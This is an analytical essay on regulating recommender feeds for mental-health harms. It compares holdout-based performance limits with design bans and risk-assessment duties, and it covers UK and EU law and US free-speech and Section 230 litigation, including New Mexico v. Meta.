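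Experiments matter more here than access to data. *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) compares opening a platform's records without running trials to giving researchers a drug trial's outcomes without telling them who took the placebo.

A holdout misses harm that both versions do equally, so an existing feed can pass if it gets no worse. It can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a rule requires a test every quarter and allows users' well-being to be up to 0.05 SD lower than the holdout group's, and a company's changes cause a lasting fall of 0.02 SD each quarter. If a new holdout group is chosen each quarter, the company passes every test, and after two years its users are 0.16 SD worse off. If the same people stay on the original version throughout, the gap reaches 0.06 SD in the third quarter and triggers the rule. The length of the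 holdout therefore matters as much as how often it is checked.

### Who would have to comply

Obligations would grow with the number of users, so that start-ups face little burden:

| Monthly users | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for evaluating possible structural harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on those harms consistently |
| 50 million | Carry out enforceable quarterly assessments of the product's total effect, with results for key subgroups |
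| 100 million | Carry out the assessments monthly, and separately test rollouts in any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

The duties would extend beyond social media. They could cover generative AI built into a large search engine and Netflix's recommendations, though not the films and series themselves.

Lubin and Gilbert divide the administration of such regulation into nine steps. A regulator, or the company itself, first chooses which harms to address. It then defines the metrics, including the subgroups to examine and the size of effect that should trigger intervention, and decides how many users a product must have before the rules apply. Next it builds the measuring tools, appoints evaluators who are independent of the product's developers, and writes the reporting rules. The last three steps are to track the company's fixes, to escalate if those fixes fail or are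 never made, and to revise the system as people learn from it.

Before a bad result can be fixed, someone has to connect it to a decision. Lubin and Gilbert suggest building on Reward Reports, a form of documentation that Gilbert helped devise. A company would keep a log of who changed the system, why, and what effects would lead them to reverse the change.

The white paper doesn't specify how large an effect should trigger intervention, and the regime depends on that number. Lubin and Gilbert count a change as meaningful in one passage if it can have a measurable effect on a population, but in another they reserve mandatory changes for strong, observable and preventable harms. A company with millions of users can measure effects that nobody would call strong. If a regulator intervened at every measurable decline, it would intervene constantly, but if it waited for a large decline, it might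 never act.

They also leave open who should be in charge. In their 2022 poster, they wrote that a new federal agency might someday be needed, but only after data had tied structural harms to specific design decisions. By 2023 they thought the public health model pointed to an agency that would set targets and carry out inspections. They hoped companies would adopt the framework voluntarily, but acknowledged that many employees who tried to put safety ahead of growth had left.

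### What the proposal can't do

Lubin and Gilbert would keep moderation for acute harms, along with the legal protections that let American platforms remove posts and accounts. They also accept that surveys will miss some groups, such as people drifting towards violent extremism, who are unlikely to fill in questionnaires about trust. Moderation therefore has to deal with them once the danger is acute.

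The largest concession is that the existence of the harms is "highly contested". Reviewers still disagree. The World Happiness Report (2026) argues that the risks to individual users are varied and widespread enough to amount to harm to the population. But a committee of the US National Academies did not think the literature showed that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, according to Techdirt's *Yet Another Massive Study Says There’s No Evidence That Social Media Is Inherently Harmful To Teens*.

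Lubin and Gilbert think this uncertainty favours their approach, because the limits on a product apply only after someone has demonstrated harm. In practice, the first real obligation would be the duty to measure. A company whose feed did no damage would pay for the surveys and holdouts and little else.

### Are readers like patients?

Before the white paper appeared, the media scholar C. W. Anderson argued in *Fake News is Not a Virus* (2020) that much research on platforms treats messages as if they spread through a network and cause behaviour the way germs cause disease, and leaves out how people interpret them. The article is about political disinformation, but the objection applies equally to a theory that treats posts as water that users drink.

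Anderson's best example is the 1938 radio drama *War of the Worlds*, about a Martian invasion. Newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, exaggerated the panic it caused among Americans. In the first 30 interviews with listeners, the researcher Herta Herzog found that a good number had checked the broadcast's claims, for instance by asking friends or family. The listeners all heard the same broadcast, but its effect depended on whom they could ask and how critically they listened.

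Anderson also thinks that the available data shape the theory. Facebook records what people click and share, so researchers come to see people as creatures that respond to stimuli, and campaigns and platforms then treat them that way. Funding reinforces this view. The Knight Foundation, for example, put $50 million into research on digital media and democracy, including studies of how disinformation spreads.

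Lubin and Gilbert agree that people can interpret a post in many ways, that behavioural data alone can't reveal harm, and that groups may hold incompatible ideas of what is good for them. They answer that these problems follow partly from design choices that companies could make differently, and that nobody can study those choices properly without the infrastructure they propose. They complain that scholars in this tradition avoid the question of how platforms ought to work. They also cite Anderson for the view that oversight of platforms should focus mainly on power. This only partly answers the argument, because Anderson's article ends by asking researchers to take people's own interpretations seriously.

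A randomised trial can measure a recommender system's effect on a population without assuming that a post affects everyone in the same way. One girl may laugh at a dieting video while another skips dinner after watching it, and the trial will measure the net effect. Trials can also use depression questionnaires to collect people's own reports of how they feel, which click records don't include.

Anderson's objection still matters after a bad result. Engineers would learn from worse PHQ-2 scores that something had gone wrong, but not what the feed had meant to its users, so they might not know what to fix. By asking teenagers, Bejar's team at Facebook learned why harmless-looking posts upset them. A regulator that adopted the trials would also need that kind of research.

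### From regulators to courts

Lubin's later work relies more on judges than on a new agency. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a template that a court could adapt after a verdict or settlement against a platform. Its ten co-authors include public health researchers, lawyers and Jonathan Stray, who has written on recommenders and human values. Three of them, including Lubin, had been advising an attorney general in social media litigation. The co-authors cite the settlements with tobacco companies and opioid distributors as precedents. They warn, however, that critics faulted the tobacco deal for doing too little to curb smoking-related harms and blamed the opioid deal for hindering the supply of drugs that treat addiction.

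The court would require the company to run a universal holdout, which withholds every product update from some users for a period, with comparisons typically at six or twelve months. Updates that would be unethical to withhold, such as an important safety fix, could be exempt. Outside experts would also see the product teams' goals and experiment results. Independent researchers would repeatedly survey users of several platforms, with questions like those in Instagram's BEEF survey. Lubin and colleagues report that 11% of users aged 13 to 15 in the BEEF survey said they had been bullied in the past week, about half the figure in Bejar's testimony.

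The 2025 plan also retreats from an important part of the white paper. Lubin and colleagues say that typical health measures may not respond to short-term changes in a platform's design, partly because many other things affect depression. Company experiments would therefore track more immediate effects, such as bad experiences, body dissatisfaction and lost sleep, while outside surveys would track depression and well-being over six months or more. By this reasoning, a month seems too short for the white paper's assessments to detect the harm that most concerned its authors.

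A drawback of this change is that neither the experiments nor the surveys show by themselves that a design caused depression. The experiments can show that a design caused more bad experiences, and the surveys can show that people who have bad experiences later become depressed. As a partial solution, Lubin and colleagues suggest that researchers could directly compare the health of people inside and outside the holdout group, if enough survey participants belong to it and privacy protections allow.

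*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also takes up the universal holdout. It reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies from technology, public health and civil rights cases, and recommends holdouts, independent user surveys, bans on unsafe features and safer default settings. Three of the paper's eight authors had worked on the 2025 plan, so it develops the same idea and is not an independent endorsement.

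Lubin has also shifted his emphasis from the average user to the most exposed. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning they injured public health, safety and welfare in the state. Lubin, who had testified as an expert for New Mexico, discussed the case in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026). He recalls a 2017 email in which the head of Instagram remarked that 1.3% of American users spending 30 or more hours a week on the app "sounds like a lot". Lubin argues that the worst harms fall on these heavy users, and that talking about small effects on typical users hides those harms.

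If a feed lowered the well-being of 1% of its users by a full standard deviation (SD) and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD, so a whole-product holdout could easily fail to detect the harm. The 2025 plan therefore calls for extra sampling of the heaviest users, perhaps the top 1% or even 0.1%. Researchers would have to select them by how much they used the app before the experiment, because a feed that creates heavy users would otherwise change who was in the group.

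Lubin reads the ruling as showing that companies should be judged by outcomes for their most affected users. But the orders he lists are mostly rules about features and procedures. Meta, which says it will appeal, must hide like counts from under-18s, stop most notifications to them at night and during school, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Instagram and Facebook, or about three hours a day. The judge declined to restrict recommendation algorithms, autoplay or infinite scroll. None of the listed orders sets a minimum level of well-being for New Mexico's teenagers.

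## The case for duties on design and process

Some lawyers and regulators prefer duties on design and process, which would require companies to build or drop certain features and follow certain procedures. They argue that single posts are too small a target and that effects on populations are too hard to prove. For example, an inspector with a phone and a teenager's account can check whether Meta obeys New Mexico's order against night-time notifications. Finding out whether Instagram has worsened depression among the state's teenagers would take a holdout group, thousands of survey answers and probably a court dispute over statistics.

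In *Regulating Recommending*, the legal scholar Cobbe (2022) argues against regulating individual posts. In her view, an extremist conspiracy video on YouTube matters little if ten people see it, but a good deal if YouTube's recommender shows it to ten million people alongside similar videos that make it look credible. Rules about what users post do not address this amplification, and they also restrict speech that would be legal offline.

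Her argument doesn't by itself favour design duties over limits on measured harm, since a feed's total effect also depends on how it distributes posts. The preference for design duties rests on how hard it is to prove harm, a difficulty Lubin and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 plan. A regulator who waits for a clear result could spend years studying a version of the feed that the company has already replaced.

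### Rules on means, performance and management

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and the political scientist David Lazer distinguished three kinds of rule in a 2003 article on what they called management-based regulation. A rule on means, such as a ban on autoplay, specifies what a firm must do. A rule on performance, such as Lubin and Gilbert's limits on harm to a population, sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. A rule on management, such as a compulsory risk assessment, makes the firm study its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

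Food safety law uses all three. Dairies pasteurise milk by heating it to about 72°C for 15 seconds. Regulators could make this a rule because they knew what kills the bacteria and that the same treatment would work in every dairy. An inspector can check compliance from a temperature log. Rules like this fail when firms differ too much for one remedy to suit them all, or when the regulator has misunderstood the cause of the harm.

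In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture set a performance rule for ground beef that allowed Salmonella in no more than five of 53 samples. A rule of this kind requires a measure that reflects what the firm itself does. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that failed the test three times, objected that the bacteria could have been in the meat when it arrived. A federal appeals court agreed in 2001 and struck down the standard. A platform that failed a test of its users' well-being could similarly object that many teenagers were unhappy before they opened the app. A randomised holdout would answer that objection, but the beef inspectors had nothing comparable.

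The 1996 rule also required each meat plant to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits there, monitor them and keep records. Under this kind of rule, the regulator has to be able to tell a competent plan from a bad one, but doesn't need to know the solution. A filthy factory can still have good paperwork. In 2008 a private auditor rated a peanut plant in Georgia "superior", and within a year Salmonella from the company's products had killed nine people.

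| Kind of rule | Example for a feed | What the regulator must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | No autoplay for under-18s | That autoplay does harm on every platform covered | The company finds another feature with the same effect |
| Performance | Users' well-being no more than 0.05 SD below a holdout group's | How to measure the harm and trace it to the feed | The measure misses the harm, or the company learns to pass the test |
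| Management | A yearly assessment of risks to children, with a plan to reduce them | What a competent assessment looks like | The company writes a good document and changes little |

Coglianese and Lazer thought management rules made most sense where firms vary a lot and results are hard to measure. Feeds seem to fit that description. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out, for example, that a platform where users don't follow accounts could not comply with a rule to show only posts from followed accounts. This reasoning favours requiring risk assessments and plans. Legislators began with those requirements, but by 2026 both Britain and the European Union were moving towards bans on particular features or on children's accounts.

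### The British duty of care

Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed the British approach from 2018 in work for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity. They compared a social media service to a workplace or a theme park. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 makes employers responsible for keeping people reasonably safe, without listing every dangerous machine, and an inspector can ask what they have done about it. Woods and Perrin wanted platforms to owe their users a similar duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

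Under Woods and Perrin's proposal, a company would measure the harm on its service, publish a plan to reduce it, carry out the plan and then measure again. This is closer to Lubin and Gilbert than the phrase "duty of care" suggests, because both start from measured harm. Unlike Lubin and Gilbert, Woods and Perrin set no number that triggers intervention. The regulator would look at the trend and the company's efforts and decide whether they were good enough. That is more flexible than a fixed threshold, but a company would find it harder to know in advance whether it would comply.

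The British government took up the idea in 2019, but the Online Safety Act of 2023 replaced the single duty with several narrower ones, most of which concern kinds of content. A service that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them, considering its algorithms and any features, such as autoplay, that affect how much they use it. It must then run proportionate systems to keep children from seeing pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It must also protect children who are at risk from other kinds of content, including bullying, violent material and dangerous stunts.

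Ofcom, the communications regulator, turned these duties into a code that has applied since July 2025. A platform whose feed poses a medium or high risk must keep material that probably belongs to the first category out of children's feeds and give much less prominence to the second. Ofcom added content that shames people for their bodies or promotes hopelessness to the material that platforms should make less prominent. Larger services must also let children say when they don't want more of something.

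These are rules about ranking, but the ranking depends on a judgement about each post. A video that encourages fasting for days should disappear from a 14-year-old's feed, but sixty cheerful videos about calorie counting would probably stay if none of them encouraged an eating disorder or shamed anyone. The Act requires the company to consider autoplay and repetition in its risk assessment, but the code's measures for feeds mostly act on categories of content, so the code addresses only part of the exposure pattern that worries Lubin and Gilbert.

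A company that follows the code also counts as having complied with the duty. This is fair to companies, which would otherwise have to guess what the duty requires. But it weakens the duty of care, because it in effect turns a requirement to manage risk into a list of required measures, and a platform that discovers a risk the code omits has less reason to act on it.

In 2026 Ofcom was still finding out whether platforms follow the code. In July it began investigating whether TikTok was doing enough to protect children from harmful content (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*). In October it published the first *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which the Act requires at least every three years. Annual or quarterly measurements would be far more useful for judging a feed that changes every few weeks.

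The British government has decided to bar under-16s from social media. According to *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Ofcom has backed four kinds of age check to enforce the ban, and many adults will have to verify their ages too. An age limit is the bluntest of the rules on means, since the regulator can enforce it without understanding how feeds work. The limit does nothing for a 17-year-old with an eating disorder, who will still depend on the code.

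### The Better Feeds proposals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's experts want to change feeds rather than keep people off them. Their consensus proposals cover disclosure, defaults and long-run experiments, though not every member supports them in full.

A platform would publish the data that feed its recommender, the weights in its formula, the metrics it uses to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which it judges its product teams. The team metrics could be the most revealing, because engineers who are paid to raise time spent this quarter will look for ways to raise it, whatever weights the company published last month.

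Platforms would have to give users an easy choice between recommenders, at least one of them optimised for long-term value. Users could also name kinds of items they want to see or block, and platforms would have to honour those preferences. Minors would get the long-term version by default. If a platform didn't know enough about what gives minors long-term value, it would have to show them a feed without personalisation. For countries outside the United States, the group would make long-term value the default for adults as well, and would require platforms to measure and publish the total harm that their recommenders do to at-risk groups. It left these two proposals out of its core guidance, which it wrote with American law in mind.

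Long-term value here means roughly what people still endorse after they click. The experts see a use for some engagement data, because writing a long comment, answering a survey or buying something is better evidence of what a person wants than a like or a few seconds of passive scrolling. They cite a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they disliked them. Zuckerberg called this pattern natural, but the experts disagree because creators learn what the ranking rewards and make more of it.

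The company chooses the metric, which is a weakness. It could decide, for instance, that a user gets long-term value if she still opens the app every day a year later, which would count a girl who can't stop scrolling as a success. Publishing the metric would expose such a choice to criticism, but the guidance wouldn't forbid it.

The 12-month holdouts, with published results and an independent audit, would supply some of the missing discipline. Lubin, who belongs to the group, and Gilbert want the same instrument. Unlike their proposal, the Better Feeds guidance sets no result that a company must achieve. It requires the company to run the experiment and lets journalists, parents, investors and courts react to the findings. In Coglianese's terms, this is a management rule that also produces the data for a performance rule.

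### Why newest-first is a poor remedy

Many legislators favour a simpler design rule under which platforms show posts in chronological order unless the user asks for something else. Cobbe also wants this as the default. The Knight-Georgetown experts think it is a mistake, mainly because a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often. If a user follows 20 friends who each post once a day and one shop that posts every half hour, the shop supplies 48 of the day's 68 posts, or about 71% of the feed, though she may care about it less than about any of her friends. Ranking can correct this, as X's does by lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author.

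The experts also call the choice between today's engagement-driven feeds and chronological ones a false choice, because a law that allowed only those two would rule out designs that use personalisation to give people more of what they value. The objection is sound, though it assumes that platforms would build such designs and that outsiders could recognise them. By making an unpersonalised feed its own fallback for minors, the group in effect admits that a lack of knowledge can justify a simple design. Experiments that gave people chronological feeds are also relevant, and their results vary with the harm considered.

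Cobbe doesn't expect a default to be enough, because she thinks companies would manipulate any choice they had to offer, as they have with privacy settings. She would therefore also make them keep hate speech, dangerous conspiracy theories and material promoting eating disorders out of their recommendations. A company that repeatedly failed would lose the right to recommend users' posts, and if it continued to do so, it would lose its legal protection from liability for what it recommended. She accepts that such material is hard to detect and would leave doubtful posts in the recommendations. This part of her scheme therefore depends on classifying individual posts, which leads to errors, though a post excluded by mistake would lose some of its audience rather than be taken down.

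### The EU's planned rules on addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, a duty that Cobbe called lukewarm when the Act was still a draft. In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that would regulate design features directly. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, had urged the Commission to act, arguing that business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to addictive and manipulative designs.

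The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, covers minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms any design or practice that is intended or likely to make minors use them compulsively or excessively. The article names several, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and rewards they lose if they stay away. These protections would apply to everyone unless the provider had checked that the user was over 18. Children under 13 generally could not have accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 would get a "mini account" run through a parent, with a cap of an hour a day, according to Smalley (2026) in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

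The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, covers adults too. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position on it when it was published. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that the regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force and would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

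The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would apply consumer law to free feeds by treating the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A design that manipulates someone into staying can then be unfair in the same way as one that manipulates her into paying. The proposal would also ban deceptive interfaces in general and blacklist ten specific tricks, such as fake notifications.

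Its approach to addictive features is much milder. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (which reward unbroken daily use) and certain AI interactions. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that services would have to let users disable features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that this leaves the work to users, and compares it to cookie banners. The Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted users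 to opt in, but this is weak evidence of public opinion because people who answer consultations aren't typical consumers.

The default setting for autoplay probably matters more than whether users can change it. If autoplay added 20 minutes to each user's day and 5% of users turned it off, average use would fall by one minute. If it were off by default and 30% turned it on, average use would fall by 14 minutes. The real gap could be smaller, because the people who turn autoplay on may be those who watch the most.

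### Does a ban reduce harm?

The main advantage of a rule on features is that it is quick to enforce, because a regulator can see whether a video starts by itself without statistical analysis. That doesn't show that the rule does any good. In a small experiment with American Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that people watched less each day, and in shorter sessions, with autoplay off. But this is evidence about viewing time, and Netflix isn't a social media feed. Less viewing may not benefit the viewer either, since a teenager who stops watching half an hour earlier may sleep or may open another app.

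Companies can also get around a ban on a particular feature by redesigning it. If a law bans videos that start automatically, a platform can make the next one start at the slightest touch. If it bans endless scrolling, the platform can divide the feed into pages and put a bright button at the bottom of each. The Commission has anticipated some of this. Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance, and the Commission could update its rules on deceptive and addictive design without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power but would extend it to the whole blacklist of unfair practices.

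The broader wording of the KIDS Act is harder to evade, because it would cover any design likely to encourage compulsive use, including designs not yet invented. But a regulator relying on it would have to show that a new design is likely to have that effect, and the company will reply that its users simply enjoy the feature. The best evidence would be an experiment comparing people with and without the feature, and the company has the data. A general ban on compulsive design therefore brings back much of the measurement problem that a ban on named features avoids.

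Procedural duties apply to new designs without amendment, but a company can comply with them only on paper. A risk assessment can record that staff considered the effect of endless scrolling on sleep, rated the risk as medium and added a reminder to take a break. An inspector would find the assessment complete, even though users can dismiss the reminder with a tap. Klonick feared that audits of moderation would become this kind of theatre.

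Still, planning requirements have sometimes worked. The economist Lori Bennear compared American factories in states that required them to plan pollution reductions with factories in other states. The plants that had to plan cut their releases of toxic chemicals by more, and the effect lasted for about six years. One plausible explanation is that managers who had to look for savings found some, then ran out of easy ones. This is only partly encouraging for platform regulation, because a platform usually loses money when its users scroll less, whereas a factory saves money by wasting less solvent.

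A regulator could find out much of this by phasing in a feature rule. It could order a platform to turn autoplay off for a random half of its teenage users for a year, survey both halves about sleep and mood, and extend the rule to everyone only if the half without autoplay did better. The company would have a clear instruction that an inspector could check quickly, and the public would learn whether the rule helped. Neither of the Commission's proposals is known to include such a trial.

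## The free speech objection and the American courts

Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court held Meta responsible for a public nuisance but did not order changes to autoplay. He explained in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that ordering changes to autoplay or infinite scroll might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because those features directly affect how content is presented. Every American proposal to regulate feeds faces this objection, which is especially awkward for a limit on measured effects.

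### Ranking as editing

A newspaper editor who puts a murder on page one and a flood on page nine decides which story readers see first, though she wrote neither. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court treated such decisions as protected speech and struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticised. Opponents of state control say that companies edit their feeds in the same sense. When X's staff give a copied link forty times the weight of a like, they decide what kind of post deserves attention, and they do so for commercial reasons, as a tabloid editor does.

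The fact that the author of a demoted post can still publish it does little to answer the free speech objection. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), a case about a law that confined sexual cable channels to late-night hours, the Supreme Court said that burdening speech and banning it differ only in degree. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, argued in her 2021 essay *Amplification and Its Discontents* that laws limiting how far feeds spread lawful posts raise much the same constitutional problems as laws against the posts.

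A limit on a feed's total harm could still face a free speech objection even though it would name no kind of post, because a feed can make a girl miserable through what she reads there, and American judges distrust rules that target speech for its effect on an audience. In *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985), a federal appeals court struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the city's premise that pornography contributes to discrimination and violence against women, but he ruled against the city because these effects "depend on mental intermediation," meaning that people have to take in a message and be changed by it. The First Amendment protects racist pamphlets, which work the same way.

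The regulated outcome would also depend on who picks it. One legislature may choose teenage depression, and the next may choose patriotism or confidence in the police. Lubin and Gilbert list social trust among the first things to measure, and in their own trials nurses' accounts of crowded emergency rooms lowered it. A binding limit on lost trust would give a platform a reason to show fewer such accounts, even without an official ordering it to.

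### Letting users choose the ranking

In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent services that would rank or filter a platform's posts for users who chose them. One family might choose a ranker run by a children's charity and another a ranker run by its church. The government would not have to define a good outcome. Bluesky, a small rival of X, already lets outsiders build feeds for its users.

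When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. In the *Playboy* case, the Supreme Court preferred a rule that cable companies block a channel in any home that asked. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked, but the Court preferred the rule because the government had not shown that it would fail if well advertised. A state that wanted to cap a feed's effect on depression could likewise have to show why letting users choose their ranker wasn't enough.

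A state defending regulation could fairly argue that letting users choose their own ranker wouldn't prevent all the harm. A girl with an eating disorder may well choose the ranker that shows her the most dieting videos. A household can block a channel, but it can't opt out of classmates whose feeds have made them crueller.

Competition between platforms hasn't yet produced gentler feeds either. The First Judicial District Court cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% TikTok and 50% Instagram. Teenagers therefore have alternatives, but these also compete for their time. When Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's antitrust case against Meta in November 2025, he noted that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. Meta had moved towards recommended video to keep up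 with TikTok. Biedscheid reasoned that if he put heavy barriers on Meta alone, users would move to platforms outside his jurisdiction.

### Lubin and Gilbert's replies

Lubin and Gilbert say their white paper isn't a legal analysis, but they answer the objection. Companies could adopt their measures voluntarily, and Britain or the EU could require them, without involving American courts. Within the United States, they think a duty to test and publish might be enough, since clear evidence of harm would push companies to change. If Congress set binding limits, they argue, the limits wouldn't prohibit any speech, because the regulator would look only at aggregate effects. The limits would apply only after someone had demonstrated harm, and the company would keep its existing procedures. They add that content moderation, the main alternative, has to accept or reject speech based on its content.

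The claim of neutrality is the weakest of these. Lubin and Gilbert cite *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a Massachusetts law keeping people away from the entrances of abortion clinics was content-neutral, but struck it down on other grounds. The Court added that the law would not have been neutral if the state had been concerned with how listeners react to speech.

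Under that test, the way a feed causes harm matters. If infinite scroll keeps teenagers awake until two in the morning whatever they are watching, a limit on lost sleep would resemble New York's rule on the volume of concerts in Central Park, which the Court upheld in 1989, because the message makes no difference. If girls instead feel worse because they compare their bodies with the ones in the videos, a limit on that effect would concern an audience's reaction to speech, and many judges would probably call it content-based. Lubin and Gilbert's own example, a legislative decision to limit exposure to "material that reduces mental health of ...", picks out material by its effect on the people who see it.

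This weakens the public health case for acting before the mechanism is known. A judge can't determine from a holdout experiment alone whether lost sleep or the message of the videos caused the harm. An American regulator might therefore have to establish the mechanism first or defend the limit under strict scrutiny.

Lubin and Gilbert are also too quick to say that a demonstrated harm would by definition be a compelling interest. The Supreme Court accepts that protecting children's psychological well-being is compelling, but it requires good proof and a narrow remedy. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed correlation at best, and its own expert admitted that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television. A randomised holdout would be much better evidence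 than California had, which helps Lubin and Gilbert's argument, but it wouldn't justify a limit if the effect it found was tiny.

The reply that no speaker is silenced is true but incomplete. A company that had to bring down depression scores could shorten sessions or send fewer notifications. It could also show fewer posts about war, grief or suicide, including posts by people looking for help, which might well cost it less. Lubin and Gilbert extend the regime further than they need to. If the *New York Times* were large enough, they write, the rules might apply to the division that decides which articles its app shows at the top, provided those decisions measurably affected readers. They compare this with existing rules against fraudulent advertisements and against using race to choose who sees housing information, but *Tornillo* protects almost exactly the decision they describe.

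Reporting duties are safer, though American courts have blocked several. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. It also ruled against a duty to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful content. In both cases the judges objected that the state was compelling companies to give opinions on contested matters. A table of holdout results would contain facts, and courts more readily let governments compel companies to disclose facts, at least in commercial settings, when those facts are uncontroversial. A company would certainly dispute that the results were uncontroversial if they showed its product making girls sadder.

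### Moody v. NetChoice

The Supreme Court addressed the ranking of feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas, whose politicians believed that platforms suppressed conservatives, had passed laws limiting the companies' power to remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything that the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it excludes or demotes posts in its main feed under its own standards, and that the government can't override those choices for the sake of "improving, or better balancing, the marketplace of ideas". That reasoning would make a binding target for social trust hard to defend.

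However, Kagan wrote in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to software that just shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

Most large feeds fall on both sides of this line, because they combine written rules on demotion with predictions about behaviour. A judge could protect a company's decision to demote nudity but not its pursuit of viewing time, even though both affect the same ranking. If so, the part of the feed that most worries Lubin and Gilbert would have the least constitutional protection.

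### Section 230 and Anderson v. TikTok

Platforms have a separate defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which says that nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook post defames a woman, she can sue its author but not Facebook. In other cases, judges ask whether the duty that the company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher, and if it does, the claim fails. For years platforms used this defence successfully against claims that a recommender had spread harmful posts.

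*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) broke with those rulings. TikTok's algorithm had promoted a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, to a ten-year-old girl, who tried it and died. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's ranking is its own expression, the recommendation isn't information provided by someone else, so Section 230 doesn't cover it. The judges noted that the case might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.

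Lubin and Gilbert had pointed to this dilemma a year earlier. A company that calls its algorithm speech gains First Amendment protection but risks losing Section 230. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an editor who selects other people's writing is both expressing herself and publishing what others wrote, and Section 230 exists to protect publishers. In 2025 another federal appeals court held that Section 230 did cover Facebook's algorithm, in a case about the radicalisation of the man who murdered nine worshippers at a church in Charleston.

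Even where it applies, *Anderson* doesn't directly support limits on population effects. It concerned one video, one child and an immediate injury, which is an acute harm in Lubin and Gilbert's terms. It would help a parent who can identify the harmful video more than one whose daughter saw four hundred permitted videos.

### Feeds for minors in California and New York

In 2024 California and New York passed laws against what they call addictive feeds. Under these laws a platform needs a parent's consent to show a minor a feed ranked by data about that minor's behaviour. Neither state has to show that a given feed does harm, so these are design rules. New York's ban could not take effect without rules from the state attorney general, whose office published a draft in September 2025.

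NetChoice sued over the California law. In December 2024 a federal district judge let the restriction on feeds stand for the time being, but blocked the limits on notifications at night and during school. He also blocked a duty to publish yearly figures on how many minors used the service, which suggests that reporting duties may not be easier to defend in court. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely agreed about the feeds. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so a trade association couldn't settle the question for all its members at once. It also blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, because the rule singled out speech by its content. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own suits.

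### How the trials separated design from content

Lawsuits over addiction avoid some of this, because the plaintiffs sue over a product and don't ask a court to uphold a speech law. Their model is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the families of young men who died in a high-speed car crash said that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because the company could have removed the filter without altering anyone's posts.

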